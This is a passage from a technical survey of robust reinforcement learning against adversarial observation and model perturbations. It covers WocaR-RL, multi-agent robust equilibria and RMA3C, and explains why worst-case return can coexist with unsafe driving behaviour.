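Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a junction where the policy would normally go left. Going left has a worst-attack value of 10, going straight 8 and turning right −20. With $\gamma=0.9$ and no false observation at the junction, the action would be worth $1+0.9\times10=10$. If an attacker could make the policy go straight but not turn right, the lowest value among the possible moves would be 8, and the action would be worth $1+0.9\times8=8.2$.

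Liang and colleagues prove that repeating this update converges to the policy's exact worst-case action values. The minimum depends on the policy, so a policy that responds less to false observations gives the attacker fewer actions to choose from.

#### Bounding the reachable actions

Checking every possible observation is impossible for a neural network with continuous inputs, so WocaR-RL uses a convex relaxation, which passes upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer.

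Suppose one unit of a network subtracts one copy of a distance reading from another, so its output is always zero. If the reading could be anything from 9 to 11, the crudest relaxation bounds each copy separately and gives a range of −2 to 2 for the difference. Better relaxations account for some relations between units, but their bounds can still be too wide.

The relaxation therefore produces a set containing every action the attacker can make the agent take, and possibly some it cannot. Extra actions can lower the minimum but never raise it. In the junction example, a loose relaxation might fail to rule out turning right, which would reduce the result from 8.2 to $1+0.9\times(-20)=-17$. With exact backups, the final value is a lower bound on the true worst-case value, though it may be very pessimistic.

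The critic in WocaR-RL only estimates this bound. It is a neural network trained on recorded transitions, and its estimates can be too high or too low. When actions are continuous, the algorithm also searches for the minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent, and the estimate is too high if the search stops short of the true minimum. Liang and colleagues found that the critic's estimates followed the trend of actual returns under PA-AD during training on Walker2d and Ant. However, the estimates and returns had different scales because the algorithm normalises rewards, so this comparison cannot show that the estimates were below the true worst case.

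#### Training the policy

WocaR-RL adds two terms to the loss of an ordinary algorithm:

$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\kappa_{\text{wst}}L_{\text{wst}}+\kappa_{\text{reg}}L_{\text{reg}}.$$

The worst-case policy loss, $L_{\text{wst}}$, is the negative of the average value that the worst-attack critic assigns to the policy's actions:

$$L_{\text{wst}}=-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_t)\,\underline Q(s_t,a).$$

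Minimising it makes the policy favour actions that would still turn out well under later attacks. Suppose the route past the bomb is worth 10 without an attack and −5 in the worst case, while a detour is worth 8 and 7 respectively. If the algorithm simply added the worst-case value, weighted by $\kappa_{\text{wst}}$, to the ordinary one, it would choose the detour at any weight above 1/6.

The regularisation term, $L_{\text{reg}}$, is the smoothing penalty with a weight for each state:

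$$w(s)=\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The weight is large when the choice of action greatly affects the return. In the video game Pong, it is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and low when any move would lead to much the same result. This lets the policy respond freely to its observations where mistakes would barely reduce the return. In a HalfCheetah experiment, adding the weight improved the performance of both WocaR-RL and SA-PPO under attack.

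Both the weight and the worst-attack critic depend entirely on the reward, so a state where a car might hit a pedestrian can receive a low weight if the penalty for hitting one is small. Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues use such a critic for vehicles alongside a separate safety controller.

#### Results on BankHeist

Liang and colleagues tested the DQN version on four Atari video games. The table gives average scores on BankHeist. Each attack could change the brightness of every pixel by up to 3 levels out of 255.

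| Method | No attack | Gradient attack (PGD) | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1308 | 0 | 119 | 102 |
| SA-DQN | 1245 | 1176 | 1024 | 489 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1178 | 1176 | 928 | 508 |
| WocaR-DQN | 1220 | 1214 | 1045 | 754 |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) alters each image in ten small steps to disrupt the network's choice of action, and MinBest lowers the probability of the action the network prefers. Both treat each image separately. PA-AD learns from whole games, so it can make changes that do little immediate damage but lead to more later.

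All three defences kept nearly all of their score under the gradient attack, PGD. Under PA-AD, WocaR-DQN did best with 754, which is about 62% of its score without an attack, compared with 508 (43%) for RADIAL and 489 (39%) for SA-DQN. The paper's table gives the same PGD result for SA-DQN and RADIAL, 1176 ± 63. This may be a copying error, but it does not affect the comparison under PA-AD.

WocaR-DQN took about 18 hours to train, roughly as long as RADIAL and half as long as SA-DQN. On Walker2d, the continuous-control version got about 20% more reward than PA-ATLA under the strongest attack, with about half the training data and running time. The agent learned to lower its body instead of hopping on one leg, which looks more like a general defence.

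A score under attack is only an upper estimate of the worst-case return, because a better attacker might lower the score further. SA-DQN would have appeared almost fully robust if Liang and colleagues had tested it only with PGD. A valid lower bound has the opposite limitation, since the policy may do much better than the bound. Work on formal certificates, such as *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), aims for lower bounds that hold for a finished policy.

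### Making adversarial training cheaper and more stable

Alternating training wastes data because the attacker learns from runs of the current policy, and these become out of date when the policy changes. Off-policy methods can reuse experience from earlier policies. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) combines off-policy learning with an adversary whose behaviour depends on an assumed distribution of perturbations. This lets the designer specify that some errors are more plausible than others, whereas an ordinary budget allows every error within the radius equally. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) also adapts alternating training to off-policy learning, using a technique called virtual alternation.

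False observations, like forces, can be too strong for the agent to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to their effects compounding over a run. One wrong action may take the agent somewhere unfamiliar, where the next false observation does more damage. But training against weak attacks provides little robustness.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that another method, CAR-DQN, further improves the robustness of value-based agents but requires a lot of computation.

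### Reasoning about the true state

Several recent defences try to infer what the true state might be. Suppose a car observes a gap of 8 metres with a possible error of 3, so the true gap is between 5 and 11. One step earlier it observed 12 metres, so the gap was then between 9 and 15. If the gap can change by at most 2 metres per step, it must now be at least 7, and the two observations together narrow the range to 7–11 metres.

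A belief is the set of true states that remain possible, or a probability distribution over them. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) uses beliefs in its training objective, ACoE. It reports state-of-the-art robustness against both short-sighted and strategic attackers, including some that are stronger than those used in training or new to the agent. However, its main method forms a belief from the current observation alone, so it would not make the inference from 12 metres to 8. The paper includes preliminary results with several observations but identifies the amount of computation this requires as an open problem.

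Other methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn noisy data into realistic data. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* describes two of them. DMBP uses a diffusion model to recover the actual state from the false one. Sun and Zheng use one to generate a set of possible true states, then train the policy pessimistically over that set. Keeping several possible states helps when an observation is ambiguous, because the policy would otherwise rely on a single reconstruction that could be wrong.

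Real errors also tend to persist from one step to the next. The error from a misaligned camera, for example, does not jump from one extreme to the other between frames. GRAD, a method for disturbances linked over time, treats training as a two-player game in which the agent has only partial information. It searches for an approximate equilibrium, where neither player can gain much by changing its strategy alone.

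These papers do not share a leaderboard, and a claim to be state of the art depends on which attacks were tested. On Ant, the same SA-PPO policy had a return of 3,412 under the strongest attack from 2020 but only 2,511 under the learned attack from 2021.

### What memory is worth

For small problems, Kaplowitz and colleagues avoid this dependence on particular attacks by computing approximate equilibria with proven error bounds. Their method lets both players remember the past and assumes a known starting distribution. It splits each step into two, with the adversary choosing a report first and the agent acting second. This turns the SA-MDP into a type of game for which an algorithm already existed.

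The algorithm maintains lower and upper bounds on the value of the game and stops when the gap between them is small enough. The agent's resulting strategy has a guarantee against every adversary within the budget, including those that nobody has trained.

Memory can hurt the agent if the adversary has it too. In one example, the agent chooses between two actions, chance determines the next state, and the adversary then reports a possibly false state before the agent acts again. Only an adversary with memory can tailor its reports to the agent's first action. The agent's value falls from 0.25 when neither player has memory to 0 when both do.

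In an experiment on the Atari game Freeway, memory benefited the agent:

| Conditions | Value to the agent |
|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.857 |
| Adversary, both players with memory | 0.817 |
| Adversary, neither player with memory | 0.759 |

With memory, the agent recovered about 59% of the value lost to the adversary, because it could use past observations to detect false reports. The figure for players without memory is approximate.

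The experiment covered only 12 decisions, each lasting 30 frames. With these settings, the agent could play the standard game optimally by following a fixed sequence of actions, so false observations could not affect it. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore started each run in one of two positions that the adversary could make hard to tell apart. When a fixed sequence is enough to play well, a high score under attack may mean only that the agent doesn't need its observations.

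The computation needed for an exact solution grows quickly as runs get longer. On randomly generated games with four actions, solving for eight decisions took about 52 seconds, while solving for ten took 2,200 seconds and 8.6 gigabytes of memory. Kaplowitz and colleagues suggest approximate solvers for larger problems, but these would lose the guarantee on the result.

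## Robust training with several agents

When several agents learn in the same environment, each has to deal with others whose behaviour changes as they learn. One agent's mistake can also lower the returns of all the rest. The best policy for each agent depends on what the others do, so designers can't simply look for the policy with the highest return, as they would with a single agent. They have to decide what counts as a solution before they can make it robust.

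### Markov games and Nash equilibria

A Markov game extends the MDP to $N$ agents. The agents share one set of states, but each has its own actions and reward function. They act at the same time, and the next state and all the rewards depend on the joint action, the combination of every agent's action. Agent $i$'s expected return is $J^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})$, where $\pi^i$ is its policy and $\pi^{-i}$ stands for the other agents' policies.

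The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy $\pi_*$ from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone:

$$J^i(\pi^i_*,\pi^{-i}_*)\;\ge\;J^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i}_*)\qquad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi^i.$$

Suppose two cars meet at a single-lane bridge, and each can go or wait. If only one goes, it earns 2 and the other earns 1. If both wait, they earn nothing, and if both go, they collide and lose 50 each. This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one car goes and the other waits. In the third, each car goes with probability 2/53, or about 3.8%, which makes going and waiting worth the same to the other car. The cars collide about once in 700 meetings in this third equilibrium, so a Nash equilibrium does not rule out accidents.

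### Uncertain dynamics and rewards

Agents may be wrong about the dynamics, the rewards, the current state, or how other agents will behave. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) treats errors in states, actions, rewards and transitions together, but describes handling all four as a complex problem. Most methods deal with one or two of these kinds of error.

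Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, use a robust Markov game, which has uncertainty sets for the rewards and transition probabilities. In each state, the adversary, or nature, picks the worst member of these sets for agent $i$. The agent's robust value satisfies

$$\bar V^i(s)=\max_{\pi^i}\;\min_{R^i\in\mathcal R^i_s,\;P\in\mathcal P_s}\;\mathbb E_{a\sim(\pi^i,\,\pi^{-i}_*)}\Big[R^i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bar V^i(s')\Big].$$

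A joint policy is a robust Nash equilibrium if every agent's policy attains this maximum in every state. *Roping in Uncertainty* (2024) points out that once the other agents' policies are fixed, agent $i$ faces an ordinary robust MDP.

In the bridge example, suppose the loss from a collision could be anything from 50 to 100. Each car plans for a loss of 100, so in the third equilibrium it now goes with probability 2/103. Collisions fall to about one in 2,650 meetings.

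Nature plays against each agent separately, so the agents may plan for different worlds. Suppose a storm will close only one of two roads. One delivery company may plan for the north road to close, while its competitor plans for the south road to close. Each company's guarantee still holds, but the two plans together assume that both roads close, which cannot happen. Rectangular uncertainty sets are pessimistic in a similar way.

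Zhang and colleagues prove that a robust Nash equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the uncertainty sets are closed and bounded. All the agents observe the true state, so they can choose their actions for each state separately.

The R-MADDPG algorithm adds nature to MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard method. In MADDPG, each agent has an actor network that chooses actions from the agent's own observations. Each agent also has a critic, used only during training, that takes every agent's observations and actions as input.

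Although the theory covers both rewards and transitions, the experiments add random noise only to the rewards. This noise can affect the agents only through training, because a finished policy does not take rewards as input. The experiments therefore test whether agents can learn from unreliable rewards, but not whether they can cope with transitions that differ from those in training.

In one task, keep-away, an agent tries to occupy a target while an opponent tries to push it off. The table shows how many steps per run, on average, the agent held the target against an opponent trained with MADDPG.

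| Agent's training | No noise | Noise level 1 | Noise level 2 | Noise level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 16.76 | 6.23 | 3.75 | 1.37 |
| M3DDPG | 16.67 | 9.61 | 4.19 | 1.47 |
| R-MADDPG | 5.05 | 10.15 | 7.21 | 5.35 |

Without noise, the robust agent held the target for less than a third as long as the others. It had the highest average at all the other noise levels, but each average comes from only 25 pairings, so its lead over both alternatives is clear only at level 3.

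### Uncertain behaviour of the other agents

An agent trained alongside particular partners may depend on their habits. M3DDPG, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses this by training each agent as if all the others were trying to lower its return. *ROMAX* (2021) gives the objective as

$$\max_{\theta_i}\;\min_{a_{-i}\in\mathcal B_{-i}}\;Q_i(o,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the parameters of agent $i$'s policy, $Q_i$ is its critic, $o$ contains the observations and $\mathcal B_{-i}$ limits how far the other agents' actions can change.

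The inner minimum is hard to compute for a neural network. M3DDPG therefore starts from the other agents' current actions and takes a single gradient step in the direction that lowers $Q_i$ fastest. Suppose another car is driving straight ahead. A slight drift to the right would be a little worse for the agent and a slight drift to the left a little better, but a sharp left turn would cause a crash. The gradient step moves the imagined car to the right, so the agent doesn't prepare for the sharp turn.

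*ROMAX* makes the same criticism in general terms. A single step finds only a locally bad action, so the agent may still behave poorly against opponents with very different strategies. The step may also miss the true minimum, in which case the agent overestimates its worst-case return. *ROMAX* instead uses convex relaxation, the bounding technique that WocaR-RL applies to false observations.

M3DDPG is still used as a benchmark. *SAJA* (2025), which attacks states and actions together, includes a version of it as a defence against altered actions. That version has one critic for all the agents and applies a single perturbation, scaled by 0.001, to their joint action.

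### Different false observations for different agents

R-MADDPG and M3DDPG assume that the agents' observations are correct. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, drop this assumption. Their state-adversarial Markov game (SAMG) extends the single-agent state-adversarial MDP to a team whose members all receive the same reward.

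Each agent $i$ has its own adversary, which knows the true state $s$ and reports to the agent some state $\rho^i$ from an allowed set $\mathcal P^i_s$. As with a single agent, the adversaries alter only the observations. They can report different states to different agents, so two robots in the same room may act at the same moment on conflicting observations of it.

The adversaries choose their rule after the agents have committed to a policy. If that rule were fixed, the game would be a decentralised partially observable MDP, a standard model of teams with incomplete information. Han and colleagues prove that every joint policy has a worst set of adversaries, for the same reason as with one agent.

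#### No policy is best from every state

As with a single agent, there may be no joint policy that is best from every state. Han and colleagues show this with a small game in which two agents each choose between two actions. In one state, called Match here, they earn 1 if they choose the same action. In the other, Differ, they earn 1 if they choose different actions. Choosing the same action moves them to the other state, and choosing different actions keeps them where they are. The adversaries can report either state at any time, and $\gamma=0.99$.

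Without false reports, the agents can earn 1 at every step, for a value of 100. The table shows the worst-case values of four joint policies.

| Joint policy | Starting in Match | Starting in Differ |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the reported state calls for | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose different actions | 0 | 100 |
| Always choose the same action | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Each agent tosses a coin | 50 | 50 |

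A policy that guarantees 100 from Differ must make the agents choose different actions whatever the adversaries report. The adversaries can send the same reports in Match, so the agents cannot tell the two states apart and also choose different actions in Match, where they earn nothing. Coin tossing earns 50 from Match, so no joint policy can be best from both states.

#### An equilibrium may not exist either

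In a second theorem, Han and colleagues prove that what they call a robust total Nash equilibrium does not always exist. In such an equilibrium, no agent can raise its return by changing its policy alone, and no adversary can lower that return by changing its reports alone. Both conditions must hold from every true state.

However, the game in the proof seems to be a poor example. It is the same as the game above, except that the state changes only when the agents earn nothing. If both agents choose their actions by tossing coins, their actions match half the time, even if one agent or one adversary changes its strategy alone. These strategies therefore satisfy the definition of a robust total Nash equilibrium.

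The theorem is still correct, as shown by the earlier example in which a barrier blocks one of two lanes and the adversary can report either lane. In an equilibrium, the car would have to go right on every report the adversary sends when the barrier is on the left, and go left on every report it sends when the barrier is on the right, so the two sets of reports cannot overlap. But the adversary could then swap the two sets and make the car hit the barrier every time, so it would have a reason to change its reports. Adding a second car whose actions have no effect turns this into a game for two agents.

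*RoMFAC* (2022) also defines a game with false observations and reports that the game may have no Nash equilibrium. Its training method penalises differences between an agent's actions on true and false states, much as the smoothing penalties for single agents do.

### The robust agent policy

Since no joint policy may be best from every state, Han and colleagues weight the states by how often runs start in them. A robust agent policy maximises the resulting average,

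$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{s_0\sim\Pr(s_0)}\big[\bar V_\pi(s_0)\big],$$

where $\bar V_\pi(s_0)$ is the joint policy's worst-case value from starting state $s_0$. They prove that a policy of this kind always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. The objective changes continuously with the policy, and the set of policies is closed and bounded, so the objective reaches its maximum somewhere in that set.

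Because worst-case values are averaged over starting states, the robust agent policy can do badly in rare ones. If 90% of runs start in Differ, always choosing different actions has an average worst-case value of 90, compared with 50 for coin tossing. Always choosing different actions is then the robust agent policy, even though the agents earn nothing in the 10% of runs that start in Match. In this game, the same policy is best whenever more than half of runs start in Differ.

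A designer who cared equally about every starting state could maximise the lowest of the worst-case values instead. Tossing a coin would then be optimal, with a value of 50 from either state. The right choice depends on what happens in the rare state. Losing some reward there may be acceptable, but a self-driving car that fails whenever a trip starts beside a school probably isn't, even if few trips start there.

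The definition also requires the agents to share a reward. If their rewards compete, an adversary that hurts one agent may help another, so the adversaries face a game among themselves and there may be no single worst case. Han and colleagues acknowledge this but still test their algorithm on competitive tasks.

### An equilibrium under a restriction on the adversary

He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, argue for keeping the equilibrium because agents often have different interests. All six also worked on the paper by Han and colleagues, and their model is similar. It too has one adversary per agent, but the adversary chooses an action $b$, which a function $f(s,b)$ converts into a false state.

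They prove that an equilibrium exists under two main conditions. The agents must share a reward, despite the original motivation, and in each true state $f$ must be a bijection, which means that every possible report comes from exactly one of the adversary's actions. According to He and colleagues, an adversary without randomness then only rearranges the states. If the rearrangement were fixed, the agents could learn the new names of the states and play an ordinary Markov game, as Han and colleagues show.

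But the adversary chooses the arrangement, and the conditions do not seem to be enough. Suppose the barrier never moves, a single car picks a lane at every step, and the adversary can report either the barrier's true side or the opposite side. This example satisfies the restriction, and He and colleagues treat a single agent as a special case of their model. The argument about swapped reports still applies, so no equilibrium holds from both true states.

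Equilibria do exist in some games, including the one He and colleagues use to test their learning algorithm. This game has the same rewards as the game of Match and Differ, but the state changes only when the players earn a reward. Without adversaries, the players can reach a value of 100. In the robust equilibrium, players and adversaries all choose at random, and the value is 50. The algorithm learned values of 49.99. These players ignore the reports, so false reports have no effect on them, but they give up half of the possible return.

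For larger problems, He and colleagues train neural networks with a method called RMAAC. When RMAAC's trained adversaries altered the agents' observations, it earned higher average rewards than MADDPG and M3DDPG in almost every task. With accurate observations, it beat both only in the predator-prey task. In all five tasks where He and colleagues compared them, policies that used several recent observations did slightly better than those that used only the latest one.

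### RMA3C

Han and colleagues' own algorithm is Robust Multi-Agent Adversarial Actor-Critic (RMA3C). It looks for a robust agent policy by training the agents and their adversaries together:

1. Each adversary network receives the true state and outputs a change to it, which the algorithm keeps within the perturbation budget.
2. Each agent's actor network chooses an action from its false state.
3. The simulator computes the reward and next state from the true state and the joint action, and the algorithm stores the result.
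4. A critic network learns from stored steps to predict the return, using the true state and all the actions.
5. Gradient descent ascent adjusts the actors to raise the predicted return and the adversaries to lower it.
6. The algorithm repeats these steps until training ends, then discards the critic and adversaries.

RARL freezes one player while the other learns, but gradient descent ascent updates both at once and may never converge. For example, suppose one player chooses $x$ to minimise $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. The solution is $x=y=0$, but with a step size of 0.1, each update moves the players about 0.5% further from it, so the distance doubles about every 140 updates. Han and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is not guaranteed, so RMA3C may not find the robust agent policy even where one exists.

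### Results in the particle world

Han and colleagues tested RMA3C in the multi-agent particle environments, a set of simple two-dimensional worlds with moving agents and fixed landmarks. In cooperative navigation, three agents must cover three landmarks, with a penalty for colliding. The table shows the average reward per run over 2,000 test runs, repeated ten times. MAPPO is a multi-agent version of PPO for cooperative tasks.

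| Method | Accurate observations | Random noise | Trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −388.6 | −487.7 | −537.6 |
| M3DDPG | −390.9 | −479.0 | −515.9 |
| MAPPO | −381.7 | −523.8 | −572.4 |
| RMA3C | not reported | −390.2 | −400.8 |

The trained adversaries lowered MADDPG's score by about 149 points and MAPPO's by about 191. RMA3C's score against them was only 12 points below MADDPG's score with accurate observations. M3DDPG's score fell by 125 points, so training for badly behaved partners gave little protection against false observations. RMA3C also had the highest average reward under attack in the other three tasks, one of them cooperative and two at least partly competitive.

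RMA3C's advantage was smaller with more agents. In cooperative navigation with six agents, it scored −3,079 under attack and MAPPO scored −3,122, a difference of about 1.4%. M3DDPG had the lowest score, −3,452.

The adversaries in these tests came from RMA3C's training, so its agents had already trained against them. A new adversary, trained against the finished policies, might find weaknesses that the old ones missed. The other methods might also do worse against adversaries trained to exploit them, so it is unclear whether a fairer test would widen or narrow the gap. The tests of RMAAC by He and colleagues have the same limitation.

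The tables also report only average reward. In cooperative navigation, the reward depends on both covering landmarks and avoiding collisions, so a team can make up for extra collisions by covering the landmarks better. RMA3C's agents may well have collided less often than the others, but this can't be determined from the scores. He and colleagues introduce their problem with an example in which two agents crash because one misjudges the other's position, but they also compare methods by the mean and variance of the reward.

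### The cost of adding agents

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five actions each, three agents have 125 joint actions and ten have almost ten million. The tabular version of the algorithm by He et al. must store a value for every agent and every combination of state, joint action and joint perturbation. With 100 states, and five actions and five perturbations per agent, that is about 4.7 million values for three agents and 146 billion for six.

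Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard even in a game with a single step. For general rewards the problem is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. The table-based algorithm of He and colleagues has to solve such a game at every update, and they do not expect it to scale to very large problems. Exact methods already require a lot of computation with one agent and one adversary.

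One response is to accept a weaker kind of solution. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. For example, if a traffic light at the single-lane bridge lets each car go half the time, the cars never collide and each earns 1.5 on average. A car that ignored the light would lose 24 on average if it always went and earn 0.5 if it always waited.

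*Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies robust versions of both kinds of equilibrium. Its uncertainty sets use $R$-contamination, in which nature may replace a fraction $R$ of the nominal next-state distribution with any other distribution. The worst case is then easy to compute. At $R=0.1$, the worst-case expected next value is 90% of the expected next value under the nominal model plus 10% of the lowest value of any state. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (2024) also studies robust equilibria, and illustrates them with a fishing game in which the players know one parameter only to within 0.005.

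*Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) extends robust equilibria to the long-run average reward per step. In its experiments, a robust algorithm improved steadily against a worst-case adversary and settled at a high reward, while the ordinary version did worse. The robust version optimises directly against that adversary, so the result is mainly a check that the algorithm works as intended.

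## Why a high worst-case return can coexist with unsafe behaviour

Most of the methods so far only approximate the worst-case return, and a better approximation might seem to make a policy safer.

Even if a designer could compute every policy's worst-case return exactly and choose the policy with the highest, that policy might still crash often. The penalty for crashing may be too small compared with the reward for speed, or the disturbance that lowers the return most may not be the most dangerous one.

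### When a crash is worth its price

Suppose a self-driving car can drive fast or slowly. Driving fast has a return of 100 per trip before penalties, and under the worst model in the uncertainty set the car crashes in 10% of trips. Driving slowly has a return of 80 and causes no crashes under any model. If the penalty for each crash is 100, driving fast has a worst-case return of 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 90, which is higher than 80. The best robust policy is therefore to drive fast, and the car may crash on one trip in ten.

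Driving slowly is the better choice only when the penalty exceeds 200. This threshold rises as crashes become rarer. If driving fast led to a crash in 1% of trips, the penalty would have to exceed 2,000, and at one crash in a million trips it would have to exceed 20 million.

A more pessimistic uncertainty set can also change the decision. In the example of the car turning across traffic, if the set included a model in which the fast car crashes in 30% of trips, driving fast would have a worst-case return of 70 and the robust policy would drive slowly.

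Published driving rewards often penalise crashes lightly. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives the car 10 points for reaching its destination and subtracts 5 for a collision. Counting only these two terms, a car that either arrives or crashes scores higher on average by driving than by staying parked if it arrives on more than a third of its trips. The reward also includes points for progress and speed, which further favours driving.

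*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports a similar calculation for nine published rewards. For each one, it estimates how many kilometres per collision a car must average before driving earns more reward than staying still. None of the nine thresholds is higher than the average for legally drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. A trained car may still crash less often than its threshold allows, for instance because crashes also delay it. But making the policy robust would not correct the reward, because the robust objective uses the same reward.

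### When the worst disturbance is not the most dangerous

Now suppose a car earns 100 points on an undisturbed trip, a crash again subtracts 100, and an adversary can choose one of two disturbances. Heavy traffic slows the car's progress, which lowers its return by 30, but causes no crashes. A sensor error makes the car crash in 10% of trips, which reduces its average return by 10. The adversary chooses traffic because a return of 70 is lower than 90. As long as it keeps choosing traffic, the car never trains with the sensor error.

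Training can even make the car more dangerous. Suppose the car learns to leave smaller gaps, which halves its loss in traffic to 15 but raises its crash rate under the sensor error to 15%. Its return is now 85 under either disturbance, up from a worst case of 70, but its highest crash rate has risen by half.

An adversary that could combine the two disturbances might well do so. The problem arises when its budget forces it to choose between them, or when one disturbance makes the other less harmful. For example, heavy traffic may slow the car so much that a sensor error rarely causes a crash.

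Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, distinguish a performance adversary, which lowers the return, from a safety adversary, which tries to make the agent break a safety constraint. They argue that robust RL prepares agents only for the first. In one experiment, they trained a version of RARL on three simulated tasks and added a bonus to the reward whenever the agent satisfied the constraint. A cart had to keep its pole nearly upright, a racing car had to stay within its track, and a walker had to keep its torso within limits on height and angle.

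The RARL agents violated the constraints heavily, even with no adversary present. Agents trained by ordinary SAC with the same kind of bonus did too. Training runs didn't stop at a violation, so an agent could break a constraint and keep earning reward. The experiment shows that a robust method with a safety term in its reward can still produce an unsafe policy, but a larger bonus might have worked better, so it doesn't rule out using such terms.

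### An attack that raises the reward

The most direct evidence that an agent under attack can earn a high reward while behaving unsafely comes from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They started with agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that maximises reward subject to a limit on expected cost. These agents were safe when their observations were accurate. An attacker then altered the observations by a small, bounded amount.

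The agents were simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants", each with two tasks. In Run, an agent earned reward for moving quickly and incurred a cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. In Circle, it earned reward for following a large circle and incurred a cost for leaving a smaller safe region. The limit on the average cost per episode was 5.

Liu and colleagues show why an attacker might raise the reward on purpose. Any policy that gets more reward than the best policy within the cost limit must violate that limit, so false observations that push the agent's reward above that level must also make it unsafe. Liu and colleagues also show that when safety and reward conflict, the best safe policy generally uses up the whole cost limit, which leaves no margin for errors in observation.

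The maximum-reward attacker uses the agent's value estimates to find the false observation that leads to the most rewarding action. The table shows the average reward and cost over 50 runs for each of five training seeds. The "smoothed" agents trained with SA-PPO's smoothing penalty, and the last column shows agents that trained against the maximum-reward attacker.

| Task | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, attacked | Smoothed agent, attacked | Agent trained against the attack, attacked |
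|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 567 / 12 | 552 / 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0.0 | 359 / 79 | 264 / 43 | 242 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 714 / 121 | 724 / 123 | 679 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 296 / 89 | 469 / 94 | 281 / 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 122 / 20 | 84 / 20 | 364 / 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 232 / 81 | 247 / 82 | 129 / 3.0 |

The attack raised the reward on four of the six tasks, and the cost far exceeded the limit on all six. On Car-Run, the reward rose by 11% and the cost rose from 0.2 to 184 in runs of 200 steps. The reward fell on Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, possibly because the attacker relied on value estimates that were wrong for the states it led the agent into.

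Someone who monitored only the reward would have missed the danger on the other four tasks. Liu and colleagues call such an attack stealthy, because speed and progress are easy to monitor, while a collision may happen without warning.

The smoothing penalty, which protects reward fairly well in standard tasks, gave little protection here. On Ant-Run, the smoothed agent earned slightly more reward under attack than without it, and its cost was about as high as the ordinary agent's. On Car-Run, smoothing greatly reduced the cost, but not below the limit.

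Liu and colleagues also tried an attacker that minimises reward, as the adversary in robust RL does. It reduced the ordinary agent's reward by about 65 on Car-Run and 180 on Ant-Run, but the average costs were 0 and 0.03 respectively. The cost stayed within the limit on all four tasks they tested. This resembles the choice between traffic and the sensor error, where the disturbance that reduced the return most was relatively safe.

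However, one attack from standard RL, which changes the agent's action as much as possible, raised the cost to 48 on Drone-Run. It had almost no effect on the cost on Car-Run.

#### Training against the attack

Liu and colleagues' defence lets an attacker alter the agent's observations during training and applies PPO-Lagrangian to the resulting runs. The perturbation budget starts small and gradually grows. They trained some agents against an attacker that maximises reward and others against one that maximises cost.

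Agents trained against the maximum-reward attacker kept the average cost below 5 on five of the six tasks under that attack, and on four under the maximum-cost attack. But without an attack, their reward was 11% to 49% lower than the ordinary agent's.

In theory, an agent that stays within the limit against the strongest maximum-cost attacker stays within it against every attacker with the same budget. The attackers in the experiments searched by gradient steps, so they may have missed the strongest attack. Liu and colleagues also warn that the training takes a lot of computation and may be unstable on complex problems.

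These agents had a cost limit, but their task reward included no penalty for exceeding it, so the results don't show whether a large enough penalty would have kept the attack from increasing the return. Liu and colleagues accept that a single score combining reward and cost may work in simple problems, but they prefer to keep the two separate because a combined score is hard to interpret and its weights must be chosen carefully.

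### What a penalty can guarantee

A defender of robust RL could reply that all these examples use the wrong reward. If the reward penalises failure heavily enough, a policy that often fails cannot have a high worst-case return, so the worst-case return gives an upper bound on the probability of failure.

Let $Y$ be the most that the task can pay in one run, before any penalty, and let each run that fails lose at least $C$. If $p_P$ is the probability of failure under model $P$, the policy's expected return under that model satisfies

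$$J(\pi,P)\;\le\;Y-C\,p_P.$$

If the true worst-case return is at least $v$, then $J(\pi,P)\ge v$ for every model in the set. Combining the two inequalities gives

$$p_P\;\le\;\frac{Y-v}{C}\qquad\text{for every }P\in\mathcal P.$$

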